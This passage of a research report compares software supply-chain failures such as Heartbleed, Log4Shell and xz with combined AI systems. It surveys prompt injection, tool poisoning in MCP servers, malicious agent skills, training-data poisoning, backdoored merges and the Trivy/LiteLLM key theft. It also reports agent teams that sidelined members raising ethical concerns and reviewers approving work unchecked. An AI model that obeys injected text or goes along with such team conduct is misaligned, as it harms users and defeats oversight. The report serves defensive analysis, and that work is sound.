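In tests on 13 open-source projects, Lily detected 90% of the changes that contained a backdoor and 83% of the releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of harmless changes and 4.3% of harmless releases. At those rates, a project with as many changes as xz would have had about two false alarms in its whole history, and a distribution that checked 1,000 releases would have about 43 false alarms. Each report points to fewer than a dozen lines.

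Kokkonis and colleagues name three real attacks that Lily would probably have stopped, and xz is not among them. They point out that the xz backdoor activated only when OpenSSH used xz's library, liblzma. Fuzzing xz alone would have shown nothing unusual. Someone would have had to test sshd together with Debian's copy of liblzma, which requires knowing that sshd uses it.

AI models have had some success detecting the xz backdoor. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compared liblzma compiled from the backdoored release with liblzma compiled from an earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini each described the differences, and each was then tested on whether it could tell from the descriptions that the changes were malicious. GPT-5 identified the changes as malicious from either model's descriptions, but GPT-5 mini did so only from GPT-5's. The result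 is encouraging, but it comes from a single famous attack that may have been described in the models' training data.

A broader test was less successful. Quesma, a software company, and the reverse engineer Michał Kowalczyk hid backdoors in compiled programs of about 40 megabytes and gave AI agents the tools that analysts use to take programs apart. When Quesma announced the results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the backdoor 49% of the time, and models often flagged clean programs as dangerous. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* has since ranked that model second. As with software that watches contributors, most alarms in practice would be false, because hardly any programs contain a backdoor.

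*An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score how exposed a project is at each stage of an attack like the one on xz. Its evaluation of 66 important Debian packages found a range of weaknesses. But an exposure score doesn't show whether the method would pick out the one package with a backdoor.

### Flaws between packages

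In the tests of Lily, GPT-5 and Quesma's agents, the hidden code was inside the program that the tool was examining. A flaw like Log4Shell is harder to find because it arose from features in several packages. AI systems should have an advantage here, since a language model can be trained on both the research on JNDI attacks and Log4j's code. The Next Web reports that Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, found Mythos especially good at linking separate vulnerabilities into a complete attack.

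Someone still has to direct the model to examine how projects are combined. Anthropic's search goes project by project, and each finding in its ledger records a project, a version of the code and a location. Log4Shell would fit in such a ledger under Log4j, but Debian's unneeded link between sshd and liblzma would not, because before the attack there was no bug in OpenSSH, systemd or xz to report.

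### Are fewer bugs enough?

The case for relying on these tools is practical. Most users will never understand the packages they run, and often the maintainers don't fully understand them either. Users want to avoid attacks, and an attacker can't exploit a flaw that somebody has removed. If machines can remove thousands of flaws, insisting that people understand the code first may only delay the fixes.

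How much automated bug-finding helps depends on how many flaws a program has. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* cites the security specialist Dan Geer, who asked whether you can count vulnerabilities the way you count frogs in a pond. If the pond holds endless frogs, removing some makes little difference. Ecologists estimate the size of a population by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many they catch both times. Suppose one search of a program finds 100 flaws and a second, independent search finds 50, of which 25 are repeats. Since the first search had already found half of the second search's flaws, it seems to have found about half of all the flaws in the program, which would put the total at about 200.

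Anthropic found many duplicates among its own findings, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These repeats suggest that present methods can find only a finite number of flaws. They are weak evidence about how many others remain, because similar tools tend to find the same easy flaws. After ten years of extra attention, 139 harnesses and a great deal of money, OpenSSL still had a flaw in 2026 that is rated critical in Anthropic's list of published findings.

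Attackers also need only one of the flaws that remain. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each. The attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If defenders remove 95, the chance falls to 41%, and if they remove 99, it is still 10%. That is a big improvement but far from safe, so isolating libraries would still be worthwhile.

Better tools also help attackers. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Meanwhile, thousands of reported flaws have no known patch. Schneier, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expects defenders to win eventually, though perhaps after a few years of constant attacks. He is more hopeful about software that is easy to patch and verify, such as phones and web browsers, than about cars, fridges and old banking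 systems.

### What understanding adds

Repairing a flaw often means choosing between several patches that all stop the crash. OpenSSL's fix for Heartbleed drops any request that states a false length. A patch that returned only the bytes that had arrived would also have stopped the leak and passed every test that used correct requests. Choosing the right patch requires knowing what the protocol demands. The example shows that stopping a crash and passing tests are weak evidence of a good repair. It doesn't prove that a person has to choose the patch, because an AI system can read the specification too.

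Understanding the code matters more when the best fix is to remove something, such as Log4j's message lookups or libsystemd's automatic loading of liblzma. Bug-finding tools look for places where code fails to do its job, and they don't normally assess whether the job is worth doing.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a flaw. The same code for a hidden login could be a backdoor if an intruder added it or a recovery feature if the owner did. When maintainers reject a report because the bug is outside what their project promises to protect, they are using knowledge that may not be written down. They can be wrong, as Log4j's team was when it left message lookups on by default after Löser's complaint. People who know a package well may be too used to its oddities to see the danger, and an outside reviewer or tool can then do better.

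The useful comparison is between a system that some person or AI understands and one that nobody does. Current AI tools can explain a particular flaw well, and future ones may explain a whole system, but the evidence so far mostly concerns the smaller task. A fair test of the larger one would give an AI system several packages that each work correctly on their own but are dangerous together, without hinting that anything is wrong. Researchers could then see whether it finds the danger and proposes removing the connection. They would also need to check the proposal against what the packages' users rely on, which would mean asking people who know.

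## How are AI models and tools combined, and which parts can be inspected?

Like most software, the AI systems that search for flaws are built from parts that other people publish. Some are ordinary packages. Others are huge sets of numbers or pages of plain-English instructions, and reviewers have to examine those differently.

A small company could use the layers in the table to build an assistant that answers customers' emails and looks up their orders. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to find and use outside tools.

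| Layer | What it is | Who publishes it | What the company can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | A general model that a developer trained from scratch | Usually a large company, such as IBM | Its behaviour and the developer's documents |
| Fine-tuned version | The base model after more training on narrower examples, such as customer emails | Anyone | Its behaviour, compared with the base model's |
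| Adapter | A small add-on set of weights | Anyone | The model's behaviour with and without it |
| Merged model | Weights combined from two or more models | Anyone | Its behaviour, and its parents if the publisher names them |
| Serving software | A program that loads the weights and answers requests | Mostly open-source projects | Source code |
| Agent framework | A program that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results | Open-source projects and AI companies | Source code, if it is open |
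| Tool server | A program that offers tools, such as an order search, through MCP | Anyone | Source code, if the publisher shares it |
| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts | Anyone | Everything in the folder |

Few applications use every layer, but a company that chooses a fine-tuned model also gets the base model, much as Flask's users also get MarkupSafe. Serving software and agent frameworks are ordinary packages with maintainers, releases and transitive dependencies.

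### Open weights

Many developers let anyone download a model's weights and run the model. People often call these models open source, but weights are closer to a compiled program than to source code. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and the code that turned it into weights, and developers often keep the data private. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, and many well-known open-weight models don't meet it.

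Anyone can open the file of weights, but reading seven billion weights at one per second would take 222 years and teach the reader almost nothing, because a single weight means little by itself. A user can check that the download matches the publisher's fingerprint and that it contains only numbers, since some older file formats can also hold code that runs when a program loads the model. Outsiders usually can't rebuild the file from its source, as Debian's rebuilders do with software packages, because they lack the data and computing power. Even with both, a second training run would normally produce different weights.

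Reviewing a model mostly means testing its behaviour and reading its developer's documents. Tests measure frequent behaviour well, but they are bad at detecting a model trained to misbehave only after a particular phrase. If the phrase is five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 possibilities, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. A coverage-guided fuzzer can detect when it has guessed one character correctly, but ordinary tests of a model don't show when a guess is partly right.

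Access to a model's weights lets interpretability researchers study what happens inside it as it processes text. They can sometimes link a pattern of internal activity to a concept, then change the pattern to see whether the output changes. This could expose a hidden tendency that tests don't trigger. But current methods explain only parts of what a large model does, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model is safe.

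### Families of models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. They linked each model to the ones its publisher said it came from.

One family consists of a Granite 3.1 model from IBM and its 146 descendants. Eighteen come directly from the original model. Five of these are fine-tuned versions, and the other 13 are copies with weights rounded to save memory. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own, but the family spans five generations. Some other families span nearly 40.

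A fix to a package can reach the programs that depend on it, though it may take years, as with Log4j. Fixes spread less easily between models because a fine-tuned model contains a changed copy of its parent. If IBM corrected a fault in its base model, the publisher of each fine-tuned version would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model. Users of a version whose publisher had stopped maintaining it would keep whatever remained of the fault.

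Developers describe a model's training, uses and limits in a model card. On average, a derived model's card is about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated. About 67% of the models have a card, and the median card is 238 words long. Most of the models without a card have no recorded relatives.

A short card for a derived model may be enough if readers can consult its parent's card. But about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs have different licences, usually with looser terms for the child. Google's Gemma licence requires publishers to pass on its conditions, yet publishers who change it most often switch to licences without them. Laufer and colleagues could see only the family links that publishers had recorded. I would not rely on a derived model's card for anything that matters without checking the parent's.

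### Tool servers

Reviewers can read a tool server's code if its publisher shares it. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the official MCP registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers, and obtained code for 14,353 of them. The median server had one star on GitHub, so most of this code probably has very few readers.

An automated scanner found a serious risk in 11.1% of the servers with code. Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged 56% correct, ranging from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for code that might let an outsider run commands. After correcting for these errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a serious flaw. Most of those servers accept connections without properly checking who is making them.

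Earlier surveys used different samples and definitions. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 valid projects in six marketplaces and classified over half as low-value or abandoned. Kraishan also cites a 2025 survey of 1,899 servers that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. The similarity to 7.6% may be a coincidence, since the two scanners looked for different things.

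The surveys disagree much more about tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions to the AI model in a tool's description. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 survey found it in 5.5% of servers. Kraishan found none, but the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories and could not recognise disguised instructions.

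A review also goes out of date. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their advertised description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were new descriptions, which are usually harmless, but 370 servers had moved to a different internet host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, though a takeover would look the same. MCP doesn't notify users who have already installed the server. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to see whether a tool's behaviour has changed.

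### Skills

A skill is the easiest layer to read. An agent first loads the skill's name and description, then loads its full instructions when a task seems to match. The agent can run any scripts in the skill with the agent's own permissions. Liu and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which a skill for making GIF images downloaded and ran ransomware. Once a user approves a skill, it can read files and connect to the internet without further approval.

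Liu and colleagues scanned skills from two marketplaces. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts that three other marketplaces publish about their own skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) looked for malicious skills that conceal their purpose.

| Source | Skills | Share flagged | What counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
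| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% | Any of 14 risky patterns, including careless ones |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 31,132 | 5.2% | Patterns that strongly suggest malice |
| ClawHub, in Holzbauer and colleagues | 18,412 listed | 46.8% | The marketplace's own checks |
| Skills.sh, in Holzbauer and colleagues | 86,800 listed | 23.0% | Several outside companies' scanners |
| SkillsDirectory, in Holzbauer and colleagues | 36,109 listed | 6.0% | The marketplace's own rules |
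| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 0.06% (82 skills) | Malicious skills that hide their purpose |

The figures differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because "flagged" can mean anything from a dependency without a fixed version to theft. Scanners also disagree about the same skills. Five of them examined 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33.

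Much of the disagreement comes from judging a skill by itself. A skill that handles passwords looks alarming alone but ordinary inside a password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues reviewed 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, comparing each skill with the project around it, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

That is good evidence that most alarms are false, but it doesn't show that 99.48% of the flagged skills are safe. The automated comparison used only a few hundred lines from each project, and an attacker can write documentation that fits a malicious skill. Two people found all 18 projects they checked harmless, but that is a small sample. The study also left out ClawHub's skills at this stage because they had no GitHub project to compare. In its *Technical Report* (2026), the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand.

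Scanning by marketplaces isn't enough. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed that 400 of the 620 skills its tool flagged were malicious, and 262 of the malicious skills were in three marketplaces that already run security checks. Some marketplaces only link to skills stored elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories, which a stranger could have taken over.

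Stricter scanning produces more false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a scanner from Cisco caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. If 100 of a marketplace's 100,000 skills were malicious, a scanner with those rates would catch 91 of them and raise about 55,000 false alarms. The harmless skills in that test may have been unusually difficult, since the same scanner flagged only 14% of the skills on Skills.sh in Holzbauer's study. Even at 14%, it would raise about 14,000 alarms to catch those 91.

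### A scanner that stole the keys

In March 2026 attackers used Trivy to reach LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. Trivy checks software for known flaws and is one of the SBOM generators that Bhuiyan and colleagues compared. This account comes mostly from *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, and from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

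1. In late February, attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automated build system and stole an access token.
2. On 1 March, Trivy's team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a public record of the flaw, explains that the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones.
3. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy in other projects' builds.
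4. LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised copy of Trivy during a security scan, and the malware probably stole the keys for publishing LiteLLM.
5. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes.

The malware stole secrets while the real scan ran, so users saw the results they expected. Akamai (2026), a security company, reports that the attackers also altered a scanner from Checkmarx on 23 March and a package for phone services from Telnyx on 27 March.

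LiteLLM's public repository was clean because the attackers bypassed it, as the Axios attacker did with that project's repository, and uploaded the malicious version directly to PyPI. Some agent frameworks and MCP servers depend on LiteLLM, so a developer could also have installed the malicious version without choosing LiteLLM.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain what went wrong there in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every step of the build shared one environment, which contained long-lived publishing keys, and nobody had pinned the version of Trivy, the security scanner. Adding the scanner gave one more outside program access to the keys, although it only needed to read LiteLLM's code.

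A short wait before updating would have avoided Trivy 0.69.4, which was available for a little over three hours. Aqua's commercial version never included it because that version deliberately lags behind the open-source one. Waiting would not have protected projects that used the redirected labels, because an old version number now led to new code. Those projects needed to specify the exact fingerprint of the code they wanted. LiteLLM has since begun specifying exact versions, separating the steps of its build and replacing its long-lived keys. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of packages.

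### Listing what an AI application contains

Both main SBOM formats now have fields for models and datasets. People call an inventory that uses these fields an AI bill of materials. Much of the information needed to fill them in is not available.

For the email assistant, the company could record a fingerprint of the model's weights. It could name the parent models only if the publishers had recorded them, and it often couldn't list the training data, because models have no equivalent of a lock file to record what went into them. For a remote tool server, the company could list a name and an address, but it would have to save the tool definitions itself to detect later changes.

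Even a complete inventory of the assistant would probably have left out Trivy, because LiteLLM's developers used it to check their package but did not ship it as part of their software.

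## What do the three failures predict for combined AI systems?

If AI applications have the same weaknesses as the packaged software they resemble, Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor should each have an AI counterpart. The last row of the table covers the AI models that developers now use as reviewers.

| Basis | Prediction | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heartbleed | Users of a popular model, dataset or connecting package will assume that others have examined it, so hardly anyone will | The most reused parts each have several independent safety tests, and parts with more users have more tests |
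| Log4Shell | Parts that pass their own tests will be unsafe together | Tests of whole systems find no dangers that tests of the parts missed |
| xz | Harm will arrive through a trusted contributor or a path that nobody examines | Investigators trace most serious cases to open attacks by outsiders or to mistakes in parts that people had examined |
| Reviewers that share a model | AI reviewers will miss the same flaws | Different models miss the same planted flaws no more often than chance predicts |

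### Who tests the popular models?

A company that downloads a model can test it or rely on published scores. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes relying on published scores as common practice, partly because it takes no computing power. That fits the Heartbleed prediction, but it does little harm if many others run the tests.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Many of these differences may come from test settings, because 96.5% of results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test.

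That party is often the developer. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gathered scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and about four in five of the scores came from the developers' own materials.

But popular models do attract testers. The same collection covers them well, and its gaps are mostly among less popular models and benchmarks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository in which OpenAI's GPT-4o has 4,443 evaluation runs, more than three times as many as the next model. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) found that the median model in that repository had results on only 5 of 36 benchmarks. Running a published benchmark takes much less skill than reading encryption code, which may be why popularity helps models more than it helped OpenSSL.

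Most of these scores measure abilities such as mathematics and programming, and evidence about safety is thinner. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had safety information in their model cards, though publishers often buried it in general text. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65% of a more varied sample of 100 cards mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues compared 186 developers' release reports with 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, and found that the third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did.

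So the prediction is about half right for models. Users do leave the testing to others, but the popular models still get tested, and neglect is worse among less popular ones. These counts don't cover training datasets or connecting software, where the prediction might be more accurate, since the code of most MCP servers probably has very few readers. A fair test there would count the independent security reviews of each widely used dataset and connecting package.

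### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes what is probably the closest counterpart to Log4Shell. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, warned against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. A language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions inside an email or web page, so an attacker can write text that leads the agent to send out the private data. Log4j had a similar flaw, because it acted on text it was supposed to record.

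Each of these abilities is useful, and many tools need one or two of them. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such flaws, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a user who installs one company's email tool alongside another company's web tool can recreate the combination, and neither company can fix that.

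*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that testing models separately can miss dangers. A person who combined two models could produce deliberately insecure code in 43% of attempts, compared with about 3% or less for either model alone. One model was safe because it refused, and the other because it lacked the skill. Another AI model judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

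*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. For example, one agent might be able to read private files but not send anything, while another can send messages but not read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often pairs of agent skills contain a dangerous combination of capabilities when neither skill does alone. The study labelled 1,520 skills from the ClawHub marketplace with capabilities such as reading files or sending data over the network, and listed ten dangerous combinations. On their own, 651 skills contained none of the ten, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills contained at least one.

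That figure is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because the labels came from text patterns that often matched harmless wording. Two AI raters and then a person checked 200 of the flagged combinations. After weighting, 18.2% were real risks (margin of error 11% to 27%). Roughly 4% of all pairs would then be risky, if pairs with several flagged combinations are no different from the rest. An agent with ten such skills has 45 pairs, so it would have about an 84% chance of at least one risky pair if the risks were independent. The true chance is probably lower, since a few skills may account for many of the risky pairs.

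Scanners that examine one skill at a time can still flag part of a risky chain. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) checked 612 risky chains of skills against a Cisco scanner's ratings. The scanner had rated every skill safe in 84 of the chains (13.7%) and at least one skill unsafe in 522. The paper does not account for the other six. Scanners also flag many harmless skills, so a warning about one skill doesn't mean its user would have noticed that the chain was dangerous.

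A risky pair doesn't always lead to harm, because the model still has to act, and in two tests the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of skills. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request with different skills installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 17 of 18 with no skills. In a separate test of three Claude models, Haiku 4.5 carried out the whole request in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 took only the first step in eight, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

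In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), harmful outcomes occurred in 0% to 1.4% of trials with one skill and about 34% to 36% with two. The results vary less by method than they seem to. Wang's team asked for the harm outright, so the skills made little difference. In the other experiment, one skill's output supplied a target and another skill let the agent act on it, which is closer to Log4Shell. The rate there also depended on the model, with DeepSeek-V4 above 90% and Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 among the lowest.

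### Teams, links and merged models

Combining several copies of one model can also change its behaviour. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they measured ethics mainly against the rules Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Ten tasks drew on US regulators' cases against companies, such as a bank that had grown through discriminatory lending.

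Teams of Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams scored the teams' proposals 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections didn't consider ethics. Colleagues ignored the agents who raised concerns and then stopped emailing them. Reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. The researchers compare this to diffusion of responsibility, which Darley and Latané studied in people.

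With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed for the business proposals (from 0.48 to 0.05) and for a hospital treatment task (from 0.15 to 0.01), but it stayed at 0.14 for a news recommendation system. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap. These results are the best evidence so far against the Log4Shell prediction, because they suggest that improving the parts can sometimes make the whole safe without training them to work together.

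*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that studies of this kind don't show that each agent was perfectly well behaved to begin with. Putting the agents in teams may expose a weakness that was already there. That would still resemble Log4Shell, which began as a design error in Log4j alone.

The links between agents can also cause harm. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that replacing the text agents exchange with learned signals could substantially alter how the system responded to harmful requests, even when the agents themselves were unchanged and the training for the links had been harmless. Retraining only the links could repair the damage, though this sometimes reduced performance.

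The evidence on merged models is mixed. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten merges of models that reliably refused harmful requests and found that the merged models refused almost as reliably. *AlignMerge* (2025) found a small but important set of safety failures after simple merging, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging a trained model back towards its base version lowered its scores on toxic language. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare a model that is safe alone but unsafe after merging. Merging seems to be a modest risk in ordinary cases, but a much larger one when one of the original models comes from an untrustworthy publisher.

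Researchers have found enough dangers missed by tests of the individual parts to support the Log4Shell prediction. Most of these results come from scanners or staged tasks, so it is much less certain how common the dangers are in actual use.

### Harm that travels in data

Jia Tan hid the xz payload in test files, where reviewers expected meaningless bytes. An attack hidden in training data can be even harder to find, because a reviewer can understand every document and still not know what a model will learn from it.

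*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers tell one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats, and it sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in smaller open-weight models. A trait can spread this way without anyone intending harm.

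The later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of making adapters. If that is right, the danger is narrower than it first appeared but still matters to anyone who uses adapters. The xz prediction would lose this support if the effect disappeared under the training methods developers normally use.

An attacker can poison a model with surprisingly few documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents in the training data compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data.

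The largest training set had 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

These experiments put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so they don't show how hard it would be to get 250 of them past a developer's filters. The largest model was also small by current standards. If larger models needed many more poisoned documents, or if developers' ordinary filters caught most of them, poisoning would be weak support for the prediction.

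The xz prediction has the least direct evidence. The laboratory results show that harm can come through unexamined paths, and the LiteLLM attack, in which a trusted security scanner stole the publishing keys, is a real example. Neither shows that most harm will come this way. Testing that would require a public record of how serious AI incidents began, and even that would miss attacks nobody noticed.

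### Do AI reviewers share blind spots?

A project could respond to these failures by having ten AI models review everything. The formula from the start of this report, (1−p)^n, assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent. Under that assumption, ten models that each find 60% of flaws would together miss only about one flaw in 10,000.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested whether language models make errors independently, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing AI reviewers with more accurate models may therefore make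 their errors less independent.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a model to choose the top quarter of job applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, all 20 would have rejected (1−0.25)^20, or 0.3%, of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, all 20 rejected about 20% of applicants, the rate expected from fewer than six employers choosing at random. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since every employer should reject an applicant who can't do the job.

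Suppose again that each AI code reviewer finds 60% of flaws. In the last column of the table, one flaw in five is undetectable by any AI reviewer, and each reviewer finds 75% of the rest.

| AI reviewers | Flaws missed by all, if independent | Flaws missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

If ten AI reviewers share a blind spot, an eleventh would add almost nothing. A person with different blind spots would cut the share of flaws that everyone misses from 20% to about 16%, even if that person found only 21% of flaws, the rate at which Braz's uninstructed reviewers caught the unchecked number.

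The effect of shared errors also depends on how a project combines the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Voting is therefore a poor way to look for flaws, but if someone can check each reported flaw, for example by running the program, one correct reviewer is enough.

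Some evidence points the other way. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, two AI raters from different companies agreed on 159 of 200 cases, and the human auditor upheld all 159. But the auditor could see their verdicts, which may have influenced the result. The other studies used exam questions and job applications instead of code. A better test would be to plant flaws in software, give the software to models from several companies, and compare how often they all miss a flaw with the rate (1−p)^n gives for flaws of similar difficulty.

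### Where the analogy weakens

OpenSSL was short of money and staff, whereas large companies develop the leading AI models and can pay people to do dull tests. Shen's study, in which a developer's own employees reported bad results about its models, is an example of the work this money can fund. This weakens the Heartbleed prediction for the parts at the centre of the ecosystem, but not by much for the tool servers and skills around them. Money doesn't guarantee testing. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures gave no sign that leading developers of open-weight models ran rigorous safety evaluations, though the developers may have done more than they disclosed.

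Testing a complete AI application is also fairly cheap. A company can run its email assistant on thousands of invented emails and watch what it does, without understanding the weights. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that software engineers have long tested combinations of settings for faults that no single setting causes. They can do the same for agents. But if a fault appears once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

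Automated review makes some combinations much easier to check than they were in Log4j's time. A tool by Wang and colleagues checks the set of skills on a user's machine in less than a millisecond per installation. Java programmers had no equivalent tool to warn them when a program contained both a logger and JNDI. However, the tool detects only ten dangerous combinations, and the next Log4Shell might come from one it doesn't cover.

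The comparison with ordinary software is too optimistic. Google's team found Heartbleed by reading code, but reviewers can't read a model's weights to catch what tests miss.

AI systems also behave differently from run to run. OpenSSL handled a false length the same way every time, so one request was enough to show that a server was vulnerable, and one patch fixed it. A model may refuse a harmful instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. Willison is therefore suspicious of products that claim to block 95% of attacks. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times against such a product would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

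Log4j had no way to refuse a lookup, while Sonnet 4.6 refused the harmful request in all nine of its trials. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Android phones, where the operating system enforces fixed rules about how apps interact. Much of an agent's behavior depends on its model, so a company that replaces the model would need to test the whole application again, even if every tool stayed the same.
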